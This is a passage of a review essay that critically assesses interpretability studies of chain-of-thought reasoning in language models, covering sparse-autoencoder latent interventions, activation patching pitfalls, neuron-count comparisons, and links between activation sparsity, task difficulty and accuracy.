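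Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) avoid some of these problems in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They also use GSM8K, but they take activations from individual tokens of the model's generated reasoning, insert them into a direct-answer run for the same question, and measure the accuracy of the final answer. This tests whether the model's own reasoning steps contain useful information, while Chen and colleagues' patch uses a token that comes before any of those steps.

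### Triggering reasoning with one latent

Stronger evidence that a few latents can have a large effect comes from instruction-tuned models, which can already write out a solution. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied six models from three families. They compared latent activations under direct and CoT instructions on 1,000 GSM8K training problems and kept the latents with the largest average difference. They then increased each candidate's activation separately and selected the ones that helped.

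In the main experiment, the model received the direct prompt, which told it to answer without explanation. The researchers increased the selected latents only while the model produced its first token. They avoided the reconstruction problem by adding only the resulting change to the original vector, as Cunningham and colleagues had done, so with no increase the model runs exactly as before.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K test problems, in percent.

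| Model | Latents increased | Direct | Direct with increase | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5 | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |

The gains are large, but the intervention beats CoT prompting on GSM8K only in the smallest model, and by less than one point. One latent was enough only in the two Llama models. The comparison may also understate how well CoT works in the Qwen models. On a set of difficult science questions, their CoT answers averaged 508 and 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests a limit of about 512 tokens. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, it may have cut off some CoT solutions before they reached an answer.

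As a control, the researchers increased randomly chosen active latents in Llama 3.1 8B. Average accuracy over ten runs was 26.1%, close to the 24.5% without any intervention and far below the 73.3% for the selected latent. The effect therefore depended on which latent they chose, unlike in the Pythia result.

In Llama 3.1 8B, increasing one latent changed how the response began, but that latent did not solve the problem by itself. Under the direct prompt, the most probable first tokens included "$", "16" and "12". Increasing the latent made "Let", a common start to a worked solution, the most probable first token, and the average output grew from 17 tokens to 83. The model then carried out the arithmetic over those extra tokens, using all its layers at each one, with no further intervention.

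A single latent can switch on a computation that is distributed across many activations. Suppose a latent s controls whether the model writes out its working, while the numbers and relationships in the problem are spread over thousands of other activations. Changing s from 0 to 1 can turn a wrong answer into a right one, even though s contains no information about the problem. This experiment identifies a place where the computation can be started, but researchers would have to intervene on the activations that hold the intermediate results to find out where it happens.

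Other findings are consistent with this. The latent in Llama 3.1 8B was more active on average under CoT than under direct prompting, but within the CoT runs its activity was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Increasing this latent also had much less effect if the intervention came even one token later, while the effect of increasing ten latents faded more gradually. He and colleagues infer that one latent can trigger reasoning but that sustaining it involves several.

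CoT prompting may not need this latent. Its peak activity during the first 20 tokens averaged only 0.10 under CoT, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Latent values cannot be negative, so such a large spread around a small average suggests that the latent stayed near zero in most CoT runs. Increasing the latent's activity is enough to start the working, but a CoT prompt can apparently start it in other ways.

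The candidate latents also changed with the data used to find them. The top 25 from GSM8K and the top 25 from a logical deduction task had only about four latents in common. The candidates from the science questions overlapped with those from GSM8K by about five and with those from the deduction task by about eleven. Yet latents found on the science questions also improved performance on the other two tests. Different sets of latents can apparently produce similar effects, so no single short list accounts for reasoning in the model.

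He and colleagues tested whether latents are necessary by suppressing 25 of them in Qwen3 4B throughout CoT runs. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, even though the average output grew from 421 to 479 tokens. This suggests that the 25 latents contribute to more than the decision to write out steps. However, the researchers do not report a control that suppresses 25 random latents to the same extent, so some of the loss may reflect general damage.

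A latent chosen by comparing prompts could simply respond to words such as "first" and "therefore". He et al. tested this with a prompt that asked the model to restate the problem step by step, using those words but doing no calculation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the latent was less active under this prompt than under the direct prompt, while prompts such as "Solve the problem carefully" activated it strongly, so it is probably not a simple word detector. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* instead inserts such cues into text that contains no reasoning, to see whether they are enough to activate a candidate latent. That test would also be useful for the Qwen and Gemma latents, since the restatement test covered only one Llama latent.

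### Effects through pathways the model does not normally use

All these experiments use the effects of an artificial change to infer how a model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this inference can fail when researchers patch only part of an activation vector.

Suppose a vector has two coordinates, and later layers ignore the first and use only the second. The vector is (1, 0) in run A and (−1, 0) in run B. The first coordinate distinguishes the runs but cannot affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero in both runs. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71), leaving everything at right angles to v unchanged:

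B + (v·A − v·B)v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. But replacing B's whole vector with A's gives (1, 0), which has no effect on later layers. The partial patch turned a difference that doesn't affect the output into a signal on a pathway that neither run uses. Its effect could be mistaken for evidence that v carries the information that distinguishes A from B and that the model uses this information.

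Feed-forward layers offer many opportunities for this. In Pythia-2.8B, each layer maps 10,240 activations to 2,560 stream coordinates, so at least 7,680 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found an example in a task where the model must identify which of two people receives an object. They trained a direction so that patching along it would change the model's answer. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire feed-forward layer increased it by 8%.

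However, a larger effect from patching one direction than from patching the whole state does not prove an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues had validated with further experiments also outperformed a patch of the whole state. Checking that the patched vector has a normal length does not rule out an illusion either, because a patch along one direction never changes the vector by more than the full difference between the two runs.

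In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the word "illusion". As Chen and colleagues summarise their argument, the phenomenon is inherent to distributed representations, and patching can still reveal structures that matter in complex tasks. A network may spread a variable over several directions whose effects partly cancel. A direction can be meaningful even if patching it alone disturbs this balance.

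Makelov and colleagues consider a version of this possibility. Their example can also be described as two directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel each other out. They find this implausible as a general account, because their results suggest that such a direction exists in nearly every feed-forward layer between two parts of a model that exchange information about a feature. Because these directions are so common, finding one is little evidence of where the model performs the computation. They compare this to fact editing, where changing a layer's weights can alter the facts a model states even if that layer didn't store them.

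The two sides are partly answering different questions. A patch that reliably changes the output is useful for controlling a model, whichever pathway it takes. Makelov and colleagues' objection applies when the aim is to learn how a CoT prompt normally affects the answer, because the patch then has to act through a pathway through which the prompt also acts.

The objection is less serious for the Pythia experiment than for Makelov and colleagues' experiments. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem, and SAE training does not search for directions that change the answer. But copying some latents and leaving others unchanged still creates a mixture that neither prompt would produce. In He and colleagues' experiments, the increase was 15 to 70 times a latent's average size, measured before the SAE's activation function, which may exceed anything a normal prompt causes.

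As a comparison in the Pythia case, researchers could replace the entire layer-2 vector at the final token with the one from the CoT run, without using an SAE. This would measure everything the CoT prompt contributes at that point, without reconstruction error. If the full replacement did little while patching two latents still produced a gain of 2.5 or more, the gain would probably reflect the patching procedure and not the normal effect of a reasoning prompt.

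## Neuron counts under chain-of-thought in larger models

Chen and colleagues found sparser activations under a CoT prompt in two Pythia models, but did not show that either model reasoned better with it. Yang and colleagues compared standard and CoT prompts in six models with up to 70 billion parameters and reported much higher accuracy with CoT. They counted feed-forward neurons, so their results do not depend on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream. CoT slightly lowered the total number of active neurons, but in the last layers, whether the number rose or fell depended on the task.

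### Six models and nine tasks

The models were Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B parameters), Llama 3.2 (3B) and Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B). The nine datasets cover arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation. In some, such as GSM8K, the answer can be any number or word. Others have a fixed set of answers. AQuA gives five options for each maths problem, Sports asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and Coin Flip asks whether a coin still shows heads after several people each flip it or leave it alone.

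Both prompts began with the same four example questions. For a problem about a traveller, the standard prompt gives only "The answer is (e)" as the solution, while the CoT prompt first shows the multiplication of 20 km/h by 2.5 hours. This comparison is fairer than the Pythia one, where the direct prompt contained no examples. The prompts still differ in the length and content of their examples, and they lead the model to write different text, up to 300 tokens long.

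The table shows the percent accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and whether CoT increased or decreased the number of active neurons in the later layers of the Llama models.

| Task | Answers | Standard | CoT | Late-layer count under CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Open | 17.7 | 77.7 | Lower |
| AQuA | Closed | 31.1 | 49.6 | Higher |
| Sports | Closed | 75.0 | 94.0 | Higher |
| Coin Flip | Closed | 45.8 | 100.0 | Higher |

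Late-layer counts also fell on Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions with open answers. Accuracy rose in every row of the table, whether the late-layer count went up or down.

On AQuA, Llama 3.1 70B averaged about 820,000 neurons with positive output per generated token under the standard prompt and 790,000 under CoT. These are about 36% and 34% of the model's 2,293,760 feed-forward neurons (80 layers of 28,672). Counts on the other datasets were also generally lower under CoT.

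The difference of 30,000 is less than 4% of the neurons that were active under the standard prompt. An average layer still has almost 9,900 active neurons under CoT, far more than a few. About half of the neurons would be active before training, so by this measure training accounts for most of the sparsity and the choice of prompt for very little.

### A lower total with more active neurons in late layers

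Yang and colleagues conclude that CoT reduces neuron activation in open-answer tasks and increases it in closed-answer ones. This describes the late layers, but the total number of activated neurons fell on AQuA, a closed-answer task.

The total number of active neurons can fall under CoT even if the number in the final third of layers rises, because the total is a sum over all layers. The final third of the 70B model is about 27 layers. If CoT added 200 active neurons in each of these, the gain would be 5,400. The total would still fall by 30,000 if the other 53 layers lost about 670 active neurons each.

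This example does not fit another finding, that the differences were largest in the final third of the layers. If the late layers gained more on average than the earlier ones lost, and the total still fell by 30,000, both changes would have to exceed 1,150 neurons per layer, or about 4% of a layer. Alternatively, only the last few layers may have gained neurons. Yang and colleagues plot the differences by layer but don't give the numbers, so it is hard to tell which explanation is correct.

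They also report larger differences in larger models. Some of this is due to width. A layer in the 70B model has twice as many neurons as one in the 8B model, so the same percentage change would produce twice the difference in neuron count.

### Pruning, amplifying or writing different text

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that CoT acts as a "pruner" in open-answer tasks, where many answers are possible, because writing out the steps focuses the model on the relevant knowledge. They hypothesize that it acts as an "amplifier" in closed-answer tasks because it leads the model to process the features of every option. Removing the options from the AQuA problems would test this by turning the same arithmetic into an open-answer task. If the hypothesis is right, the late-layer neuron count should then fall under CoT.

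A simpler explanation is that the averages cover different words, mainly the answer under the standard prompt and mainly the working under CoT. Suppose that the number of active neurons in a late layer depends only on the type of token, and that the prompt has no effect on it:

| Type of token | Active neurons in the layer |
|---|---|
| "The", "answer", "is" and the full stop | 9,000 |
| A number as the final answer | 12,000 |
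| "Yes" or "no" as the final answer | 7,000 |
| A token of working | 9,500 |

In a hypothetical example, the five tokens of a standard response average 9,600 active neurons on a GSM8K problem and 8,600 on a Coin Flip problem. CoT adds 45 tokens of working that average 9,500 on both problems, so the overall average falls to 9,510 on GSM8K and rises to 9,410 on Coin Flip. This matches the reported pattern of a decrease on the open task and an increase on the closed one, even though CoT neither prunes nor amplifies anything in the example.

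Researchers could largely avoid this problem by counting neurons at matching words. Both prompts lead the model to write "answer is". Yang and colleagues used this phrase to compare the probabilities of the generated tokens, which were higher under CoT, but not to compare neuron counts. Researchers could also give the model the same written solution after each prompt and count the active neurons as it processes the solution.

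Counting positive outputs also ignores their size. An earlier preprint, *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2024), measured both the share of active neurons and their average output in three Gemma 2 models and Llama 2 13B. Over the last 20 layers, CoT activated a larger share of neurons, but their average output was lower. A layer can therefore have more active neurons but less total positive output. For example, if the share rises from 30% to 34% while the average output of an active neuron falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the positive output per neuron in the layer falls from 0.18 to 0.17.

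The preprint used the same rule for active neurons as the 2025 study but only 50 questions per dataset. Its larger share of active neurons does not strictly contradict the lower total in Llama 3.1 70B, since the models differ and the preprint covers only the last 20 layers. The interpretations are harder to reconcile, because the researchers took broader activation in 2024 as a sign that CoT helps the model retrieve more knowledge, and a lower count in 2025 as a sign of more focused processing. Either result can be made to fit the claim that CoT improves reasoning, so the counts alone cannot support that claim.

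### Neurons that promote arithmetic words

A total count also doesn't show whether the neurons that switch on or off are involved in reasoning. Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens*, instead looked for individual feed-forward neurons with a recognisable role in arithmetic. Multiplying the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream by the model's output matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. For example, one neuron in layer 21 of Llama 2 7B promotes "+", "plus" and "and", along with Chinese and Japanese equivalents.

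Rai and Yao filtered the neurons by keywords and asked GPT-4 to judge the remaining token lists. They found 113 neurons related to logical connectives, the four basic operations, equality or calculation, out of about 350,000 in the model. Adding random noise to these neurons' vectors lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 16.83% to 4.54%. Doing the same to 113 random neurons lowered it to 11.37%. Much of the drop was therefore not specific to arithmetic neurons. In Llama 3 8B, noise in only 10 to 20 random neurons reduced accuracy from 45.23% to less than 2%, which made the test useless for that model.

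The study defined a neuron as active if its activation was among the ten largest in its layer. Every layer therefore has exactly ten active neurons at every token, so this measure shows only which neurons are most active and cannot detect a change in sparsity. The table shows how many times arithmetic neurons were in the top ten while the model read different versions of a CoT prompt.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Activations | Distinct neurons | Accuracy |
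|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,119 | 68 | 16.83% |
| Without equations | 842 | 66 | 12.58% |
| Addition problems only | 1,350 | 66 | 13.26% |
| Names in place of results | 1,087 | 75 | 7.58% |

Removing the equations reduced the activations by a quarter, but it also shortened the prompt, leaving fewer tokens at which a neuron could be active. The number of distinct neurons hardly changed. When the examples contained statements such as "21 − 15 = Dawson" (last row), accuracy fell by more than half, although the arithmetic neurons were nearly as active as before. Rai and Yao conclude that activating these neurons is necessary for reasoning but not sufficient. The noise experiment supports the claim that it is necessary only for Llama 2 7B.

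### Models trained to reason

The models discussed so far reason step by step because the prompt asks them to. Developers now also train models to write out long reasoning before they answer, often with reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions. Few studies have measured activation sparsity in such models, and they use different quantities, so Yang and colleagues' counts do not extend directly to these models.

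Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing CoT and direct prompts in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which normally writes its working in a marked section before the solution. In the "NoThinking" condition, they kept that section empty. They recorded the residual stream at layer 13, trained one SAE for each condition, and examined the 20 latents with the highest total activation in each.

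| Top 20 latents | Thinking | NoThinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | about 9.0 | about 11.7 |
| Highest activation | about 75 | about 60 |
| Standard deviation | about 19.0 | about 17.5 |

The strongest latent accounts for about 42% of the top 20 latents' combined activation in the thinking condition (75 out of 180) and about 26% in the other condition (60 out of 234). Cheng and colleagues describe the thinking condition as sparse and intense, and the other as diffuse.

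However, the number of active latents could not have differed between the conditions, because the researchers used Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. By the end of training, that number was 20 in both conditions. The result therefore concerns how activity is distributed among the leading latents. The two dictionaries also had different training data and settings, so some of the difference may come from the dictionaries, as in the Pythia study.

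The text also differs, since thinking sections are largely verbal deliberation and final solutions contain more symbols. The strongest thinking latent had nearly the same activation on easy, medium and hard problems (72.8 to 75.2), so it could represent a general property of thinking text rather than a step in solving the problem. Suppressing each of the three strongest latents consistently made the model worse at formatting formulas and final answers, which suggests that these latents are at least partly involved in the form of the output.

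Szatkowski and colleagues compared how well two versions of Qwen3-4B tolerate the removal of small activations, a method that doesn't require SAEs. The version trained to reason was slightly more robust on GSM8K than the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is weak evidence that a reasoning model needs fewer of its activations, because it comes from one pair of models and the difference was small.

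*Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares correct and incorrect responses from the same model. The researchers used a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to generate 64 responses to each problem from a mathematics competition. They counted a feed-forward neuron as active if its estimated contribution to the chosen token exceeded a threshold, then counted the distinct neurons that were active at any point in each response. Correct responses activated fewer distinct neurons than incorrect ones. Longer responses have more opportunities to activate new neurons, but the difference remained when the researchers compared responses after the same number of tokens.

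Easier problems could produce both more correct answers and fewer active neurons. Ruling this out requires comparing responses to the same problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues did this by selecting the response with the fewest active neurons for each problem. On two years of the competition, the selected responses were 85.0% accurate, compared with an average of 74.6% for all responses. On three coding benchmarks, the same rule performed worse than the average. The link between fewer active neurons and correct answers therefore doesn't hold for every kind of task. Because all the responses contained reasoning, the comparison also doesn't show how reasoning itself affects the number of active neurons.

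A count can also miss differences in which neurons are active, because increases in some neurons can cancel out decreases in others. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) compares activations at the last token in Qwen3 models. One neuron in layer 27 was much more active when the reasoning succeeded, while two neurons in layer 26 were more active when it failed.

### Reinforcement learning and the connections between layers

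*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares four pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model with about 7 billion parameters before and after further training. Three pairs used online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own solutions during training and receives rewards for them. The fourth used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

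Despite the title, they did not count neurons. They measured connections between the parts of a model, such as the path from the attention part of one layer to the feed-forward part of a later one. For a sender with output O and a receiver with input H, the estimated importance of the connection is

I = −⟨∇L, O⟩

where ∇L is the gradient of the model's prediction error L with respect to H, and the brackets denote a dot product. This approximates how much the error would change without the sender's contribution. "Activation intensity" is the average absolute value of I over all connections.

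In the three pairs with online reinforcement learning, intensity generally rose. On GSM8K, when the researchers used the longest portion of the responses, it rose by 13% in DeepSeek-Math and 20% in Mistral. The kurtosis of the importance scores fell from 402 to 249 in DeepSeek-Math and from 316 to 218 in Mistral. Most exceptions occurred when the researchers used only a short initial portion of the responses. DPO also lowered kurtosis but did not consistently raise intensity.

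Zhang and colleagues used only questions that both models in a pair had answered correctly, with responses of similar length, and cut all responses to the same number of tokens. In this comparison, the importance of connections became less concentrated after reinforcement learning.

A rise in intensity does not mean that more neurons became active. If a layer's output changes from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (3, 0, 0, 0), it becomes longer and its connections may become stronger, but the number of active coordinates falls from four to one. Intensity can also rise with no change in activations, because it depends on the gradient as well as the output.

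Zhang and colleagues measure diversity as the entropy of a histogram of the absolute values of I. If every connection were equally important, all values would fall into the same bin and the entropy would be zero. A higher score therefore means that connection strengths vary more, not that the model uses more of them. The lower kurtosis is better evidence of broader use.

The researchers also tried to test whether these changes cause the gains in accuracy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K at two sampling temperatures, which control how random its solutions are. At the lower temperature, intensity reached a higher peak and accuracy rose to 51.2%. At the higher temperature, accuracy levelled off at about 36.5%. But temperature affects everything the model learns from its own solutions, so better learning could have produced both the higher accuracy and the stronger connections.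 To find out whether stronger connections improve accuracy, researchers would have to change their strength directly while keeping the rest of the training the same.

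## Whether sparser activations go with better reasoning

Chen and colleagues present two effects of a CoT prompt side by side. It improves a model's answers and makes the model's activations sparser, which they read as a sign of more focused processing. They do not state that sparser activations indicate better reasoning, but a reader could easily draw that conclusion from the two effects.

The last step does not follow because one prompt can have two effects that are otherwise unrelated or even opposed. The invented figures below are for one model answering easy and hard problems under both prompts.

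| Prompt | Problems | Sparsity score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Easy | 0.50 | 60% |
| Direct | Hard | 0.60 | 10% |
| CoT | Easy | 0.55 | 90% |
| CoT | Hard | 0.65 | 40% |

CoT raises both sparsity and accuracy on both kinds of problem. Under either prompt, however, the model is more often wrong on the problems where its activations are sparser. Using sparse activations to pick out correct answers would therefore work worse than picking at random.

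It is also unproven that the two Pythia models answer better with the CoT prompt than with the direct one, because Chen and colleagues report no accuracy for them. They do report log-probabilities, but only to compare patched and unpatched runs under the same prompt.

In work accepted at NeurIPS 2026, Jin and colleagues found that harder inputs produce sparser activations in a model's last layer. This is the most extensive evidence on sparsity and difficulty, and it resembles the pattern within each prompt in the table.

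### Four ways to make a task harder

Jin and colleagues measured the residual stream at the last layer and last prompt token. The model computes its first output token from this vector, which they call the last hidden state. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters. In most prompts, they told the model to give only an answer, such as a single letter, without reasoning. Since difficulty has no agreed definition, they varied it in four ways.

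The first test used MATH-500, which has 500 maths problems at five levels of complexity, from basic arithmetic to competition mathematics. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of energy in the top 10% of coordinates and the Hoyer sparsity both rose with the level, while the effective rank fell. All three correlations with level were above 0.89 in absolute value. The trend also appeared in a random sample of 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, which rates difficulty on a scale from about 1 to 10.

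Next, they added wrong options to multiple-choice questions from 14 academic fields, going from 10 options to 15 and then 20 without changing the questions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last hidden state became sparser at each step in nearly every field.

In the third test, the model read a short passage that was either true or altered to contradict what it had learned in training. One passage says that an equation shows that two expressions are equal, and the altered version changes "two" to "9". In Qwen2.5-3B, the altered passages changed the average scores as follows.

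| Score | Change with an altered passage |
|---|---|
| Energy in the top 5% | about +0.06 |
| Energy in the top 10% | about +0.05 |
| Hoyer sparsity | about +0.04 |
| Effective rank, as a share of all coordinates | about −0.03 |

Three larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, showed the same pattern.

Finally, they kept a question fixed and lengthened the background text before it from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Longer texts made activations sparser in the last layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-7B, but made little difference in the middle layers.

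Because such different tests gave the same result, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset. But the common factor may not be difficulty. Adding options or background text also lengthens the prompt, and some of the new options hardly make the question harder. For example, the options added to a question about the greatest negative number in a set include 1, 4 and 125, which a model can rule out because they are positive. The altered passages are better evidence because they differ from the originals by only a word or two.

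Another experiment by Jin and colleagues points to unfamiliarity rather than difficulty. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B what colour the inside of a mango is and varied the text before the question.

| Text before the question | Example | Energy in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Related fact | Bananas are white on the inside | 0.572 |
| Unrelated fact | The capital of Canada is Ottawa | 0.582 |
| Related falsehood | Bananas are green on the inside | 0.598 |
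| Random word | Promotion | 0.760 |

A random word produced by far the sparsest activations, although it adds no reasoning steps to the question. It is also the shortest of the four texts, so a longer prompt can't explain the result. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that activations become sparser as an input moves further from the text the model was trained on. A random word in front of an easy question is unfamiliar in this sense, and a hard maths problem may be too.

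### Strong trends across levels, weak ones for single problems

The correlations above 0.89 on MATH-500 are across five difficulty levels, not 500 separate problems. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Jin and colleagues note that the effect may not be obvious for an individual input.

On DeepMath-103K, they also report correlations between each problem's difficulty and its sparsity scores. If harder problems have sparser activations, the correlations should be positive in the energy columns and negative for effective rank.

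| Model and layer | Energy in the top 5% | Energy in the top 10% | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | 0.129 | 0.130 | −0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 0.271 | 0.271 | −0.135 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.072 | −0.089 | 0.052 |

A straight-line relationship with difficulty accounts for about 7% of the variation in top-10% energy in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and less than 2% in the 3-billion-parameter one, as measured by the squared correlation. At layer 8, the relationship is even weaker and runs in the opposite direction.

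For Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, Jin and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁹. The correlation is therefore almost certainly not zero, but it may still be weak, because with 10,000 problems a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce p-values this small.

A correlation between difficulty and sparsity that is weak across single problems can become strong when sparsity is averaged within each difficulty level. If sparsity rises by 0.02 with each of five difficulty levels, and problems within a level vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation across single problems is about 0.27. Averaging 100 problems at each level reduces the random variation from 0.1 to 0.01, which raises the correlation to about 0.94, even though the effect of difficulty on sparsity is unchanged.

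In this example, sparsity would still be a poor predictor of any one problem's difficulty. When two problems are one level apart, the harder one would have sparser activations only about 56% of the time. Even when they are four levels apart, it would be about 71%.

Jin and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell as top-10% energy, a measure of sparsity, rose, with a correlation of −0.915. This contradicts the idea that sparser activations generally go with better answers. But the comparison is again across levels of difficulty, and harder problems could independently lower accuracy and raise sparsity. To test whether sparsity is related to accuracy apart from difficulty, researchers would have to compare correct and incorrect answers to problems at the same level.

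### How concentration changes during training

To see how the pattern arises, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on an artificial set of facts. Each fact is a short string such as "Q1 P5 Q2", which means relation P5 links entity Q1 to entity Q2. The model learns to predict the last entity. Rules connect the relations: if one relation links x to y and another links y to z, a third must link x to z. A model can therefore work out some new facts by combining facts it saw in training.

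The researchers saved the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, every 200 steps and measured its last hidden state on a fixed set of training facts.

| Point in training | Energy in the top 5% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | about 0.275 | near 10% |
| About step 1,300 | about 0.318 | above 60% |
| Step 5,000 | about 0.278 | about 75% |

Activations became more concentrated while the model was learning fastest, then spread out again without any loss of accuracy. By the end of training, they were almost as spread out as before it began, although the model was about seven times as accurate. So a model that has learned almost nothing and one that has learned most of the task can have nearly the same sparsity.

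Jin and colleagues describe the early phase as feature selection, in which the model relies on a few useful coordinates, and the later phase as consolidation, in which it spreads what it has learned over more of them. In their interpretation, representations become dense for inputs that resemble the training data, while unfamiliar inputs never complete this process and stay sparse.

If this reading is correct, a trained model should have denser activations on facts it knows well. The researchers tested this on the training facts and two sets of new facts. The table shows results after 2,000 steps for the largest model and for one with about 170 million parameters.

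| Facts | Accuracy, 1.34B | Energy in the top 5%, 1.34B | Accuracy, 170M | Energy in the top 5%, 170M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From training | 83% | 30.00% | 85% | 27.70% |
| New, medium | 63% | 30.23% | 56% | 27.70% |
| New, hard | 34% | 30.55% | 44% | 27.78% |

In the larger model, energy rises as accuracy falls, as the reading predicts. But energy varies by only about half a percentage point, compared with a rise and fall of about four points over the course of training. The smaller model was also much more accurate on the training facts than on the new ones, yet its scores hardly differ between the two. Jin and colleagues conclude that the pattern appears only in models with enough capacity, in which case familiarity alone cannot explain it.

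The hard facts also require less reasoning, since they follow from rules with one or two steps, while the medium facts follow from rules with at least three. According to Jin and colleagues, the short rules are harder because they often allow several correct answers, which compete. In this experiment, sparser activations therefore go with ambiguity rather than with longer chains of reasoning.

Their mathematical account does not fit the experiment well either. It attributes the early phase to weight decay, but they trained these models without it. For a decay strength λ, the proof guarantees that the average size of the activations shrinks only while it is above

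ε + B/λ

where ε is a small constant and B is a limit on the other influences on the activations. As λ approaches zero, this level rises without limit, and the guarantee no longer applies to any realistic activation.

For the later phase, the proof shows that if the model still gets a group of training examples badly wrong, those examples make activations grow. It doesn't show that well-learned inputs end up with denser activations than difficult ones, so the central claim remains unproven.

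### Choosing worked examples by their sparsity

Jin and colleagues also used sparsity to choose the worked examples in a CoT prompt. They measured top-k energy for every available example and sorted them into bins from low to high. For each new problem, they retrieved the examples most similar to it in meaning, then selected those from the same bin as the problem. They aimed to show the model examples of roughly the right difficulty.

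With this method, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of the 500 problems in MATH-500. It solved 75.2% with Auto-CoT, an earlier method that groups similar questions and picks examples from the groups. The difference is seven problems.

Chance could easily produce such a gap. If the two methods were equally good and gave different results on 50 problems, each would have an even chance of being right on each problem, and the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of about seven. Repeating the experiment with several random selections of examples would show whether the advantage is stable.

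Even a reliable gain would not show that sparsity was responsible, because the method also selects examples by meaning. A useful control would keep that step and then choose at random among the similar examples. Another would match examples by MATH's existing difficulty labels. If those labels worked as well, sparsity would be a convenient substitute for a difficulty rating. Whatever the controls showed, they would not imply that making activations sparser improves reasoning, since the method uses sparsity only to sort problems.

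### Early layers and the last layer

The Pythia results and those of Jin and colleagues could both be correct, because the two studies differ in many ways. They seem to conflict because activations should be denser under a CoT prompt if worked examples make a problem easier or more familiar, yet Chen and colleagues found them sparser.

| | Chen and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 2 | Mainly the last |
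| What changes | The prompt | The difficulty of the input |
| Main score | Share of coordinates near zero | Share of energy in the largest coordinates |
| Models | Two Pythia models | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models |

The choice of layer alone could explain the conflict. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, harder problems produced slightly denser activations at layer 8 and sparser ones at the last layer. A result from layer 2 of Pythia therefore cannot be used to predict what happens at the end of the network, or the reverse.

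The last layer's activations may also depend on what the model is about to write, because the model computes the next token directly from that layer. For maths problems, one of the prompts asks for the final answer at the end, which leaves room for working before it. The model might begin its response to an easy problem with a number and its response to a hard one with "To solve this". A difference in sparsity could then reflect the first word of the response. Comparing only problems for which the model predicts the same first token would help rule this out.

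Jin and colleagues also observed sparsity patterns under CoT prompts, but they describe the effects as "noticeably less stable" and used prompts without reasoning for their main experiments. Like their focus on the last layer, this is a sensible choice for studying an effect in detail, but it means the published results show the effect under favourable conditions. It is also unclear from the remark about stability whether CoT made activations sparser or denser overall.

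Researchers could connect the two lines of work by giving a model problems at several levels of difficulty under both direct and CoT prompts, measuring every layer with the same scores, and recording whether each answer is correct. The results would replace the invented figures at the start of this section with real ones. If CoT increased sparsity at every level of difficulty while harder problems still produced sparser activations under each prompt, the two findings would be compatible. If CoT made last-layer activations denser on hard problems, that would support the idea that worked examples make those problems more familiar.

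### Different responses to the same problem

Chen, Wang and colleagues improved accuracy on competition mathematics by picking the response with the fewest distinct active neurons for each problem. Their finding that correct answers go with fewer active neurons seems to contradict Jin and colleagues' results.

But the number of distinct neurons in a response doesn't measure how sparse its activations are. The researchers set the threshold separately at each token so that about 500 neurons across all layers were active, whether the response was right or wrong. The total for a response depends on how much the set of active neurons overlaps from token to token. For a 32-token passage, the total would be 500 if the same 500 neurons were active at every token and 16,000 if each token activated a completely different set.

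A low total thus means a response keeps activating the same neurons. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that incorrect responses activate more neurons because they repeatedly change strategy. The total also rose with the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when probability is spread over many possible next tokens. A low total may therefore indicate confident, consistent text.

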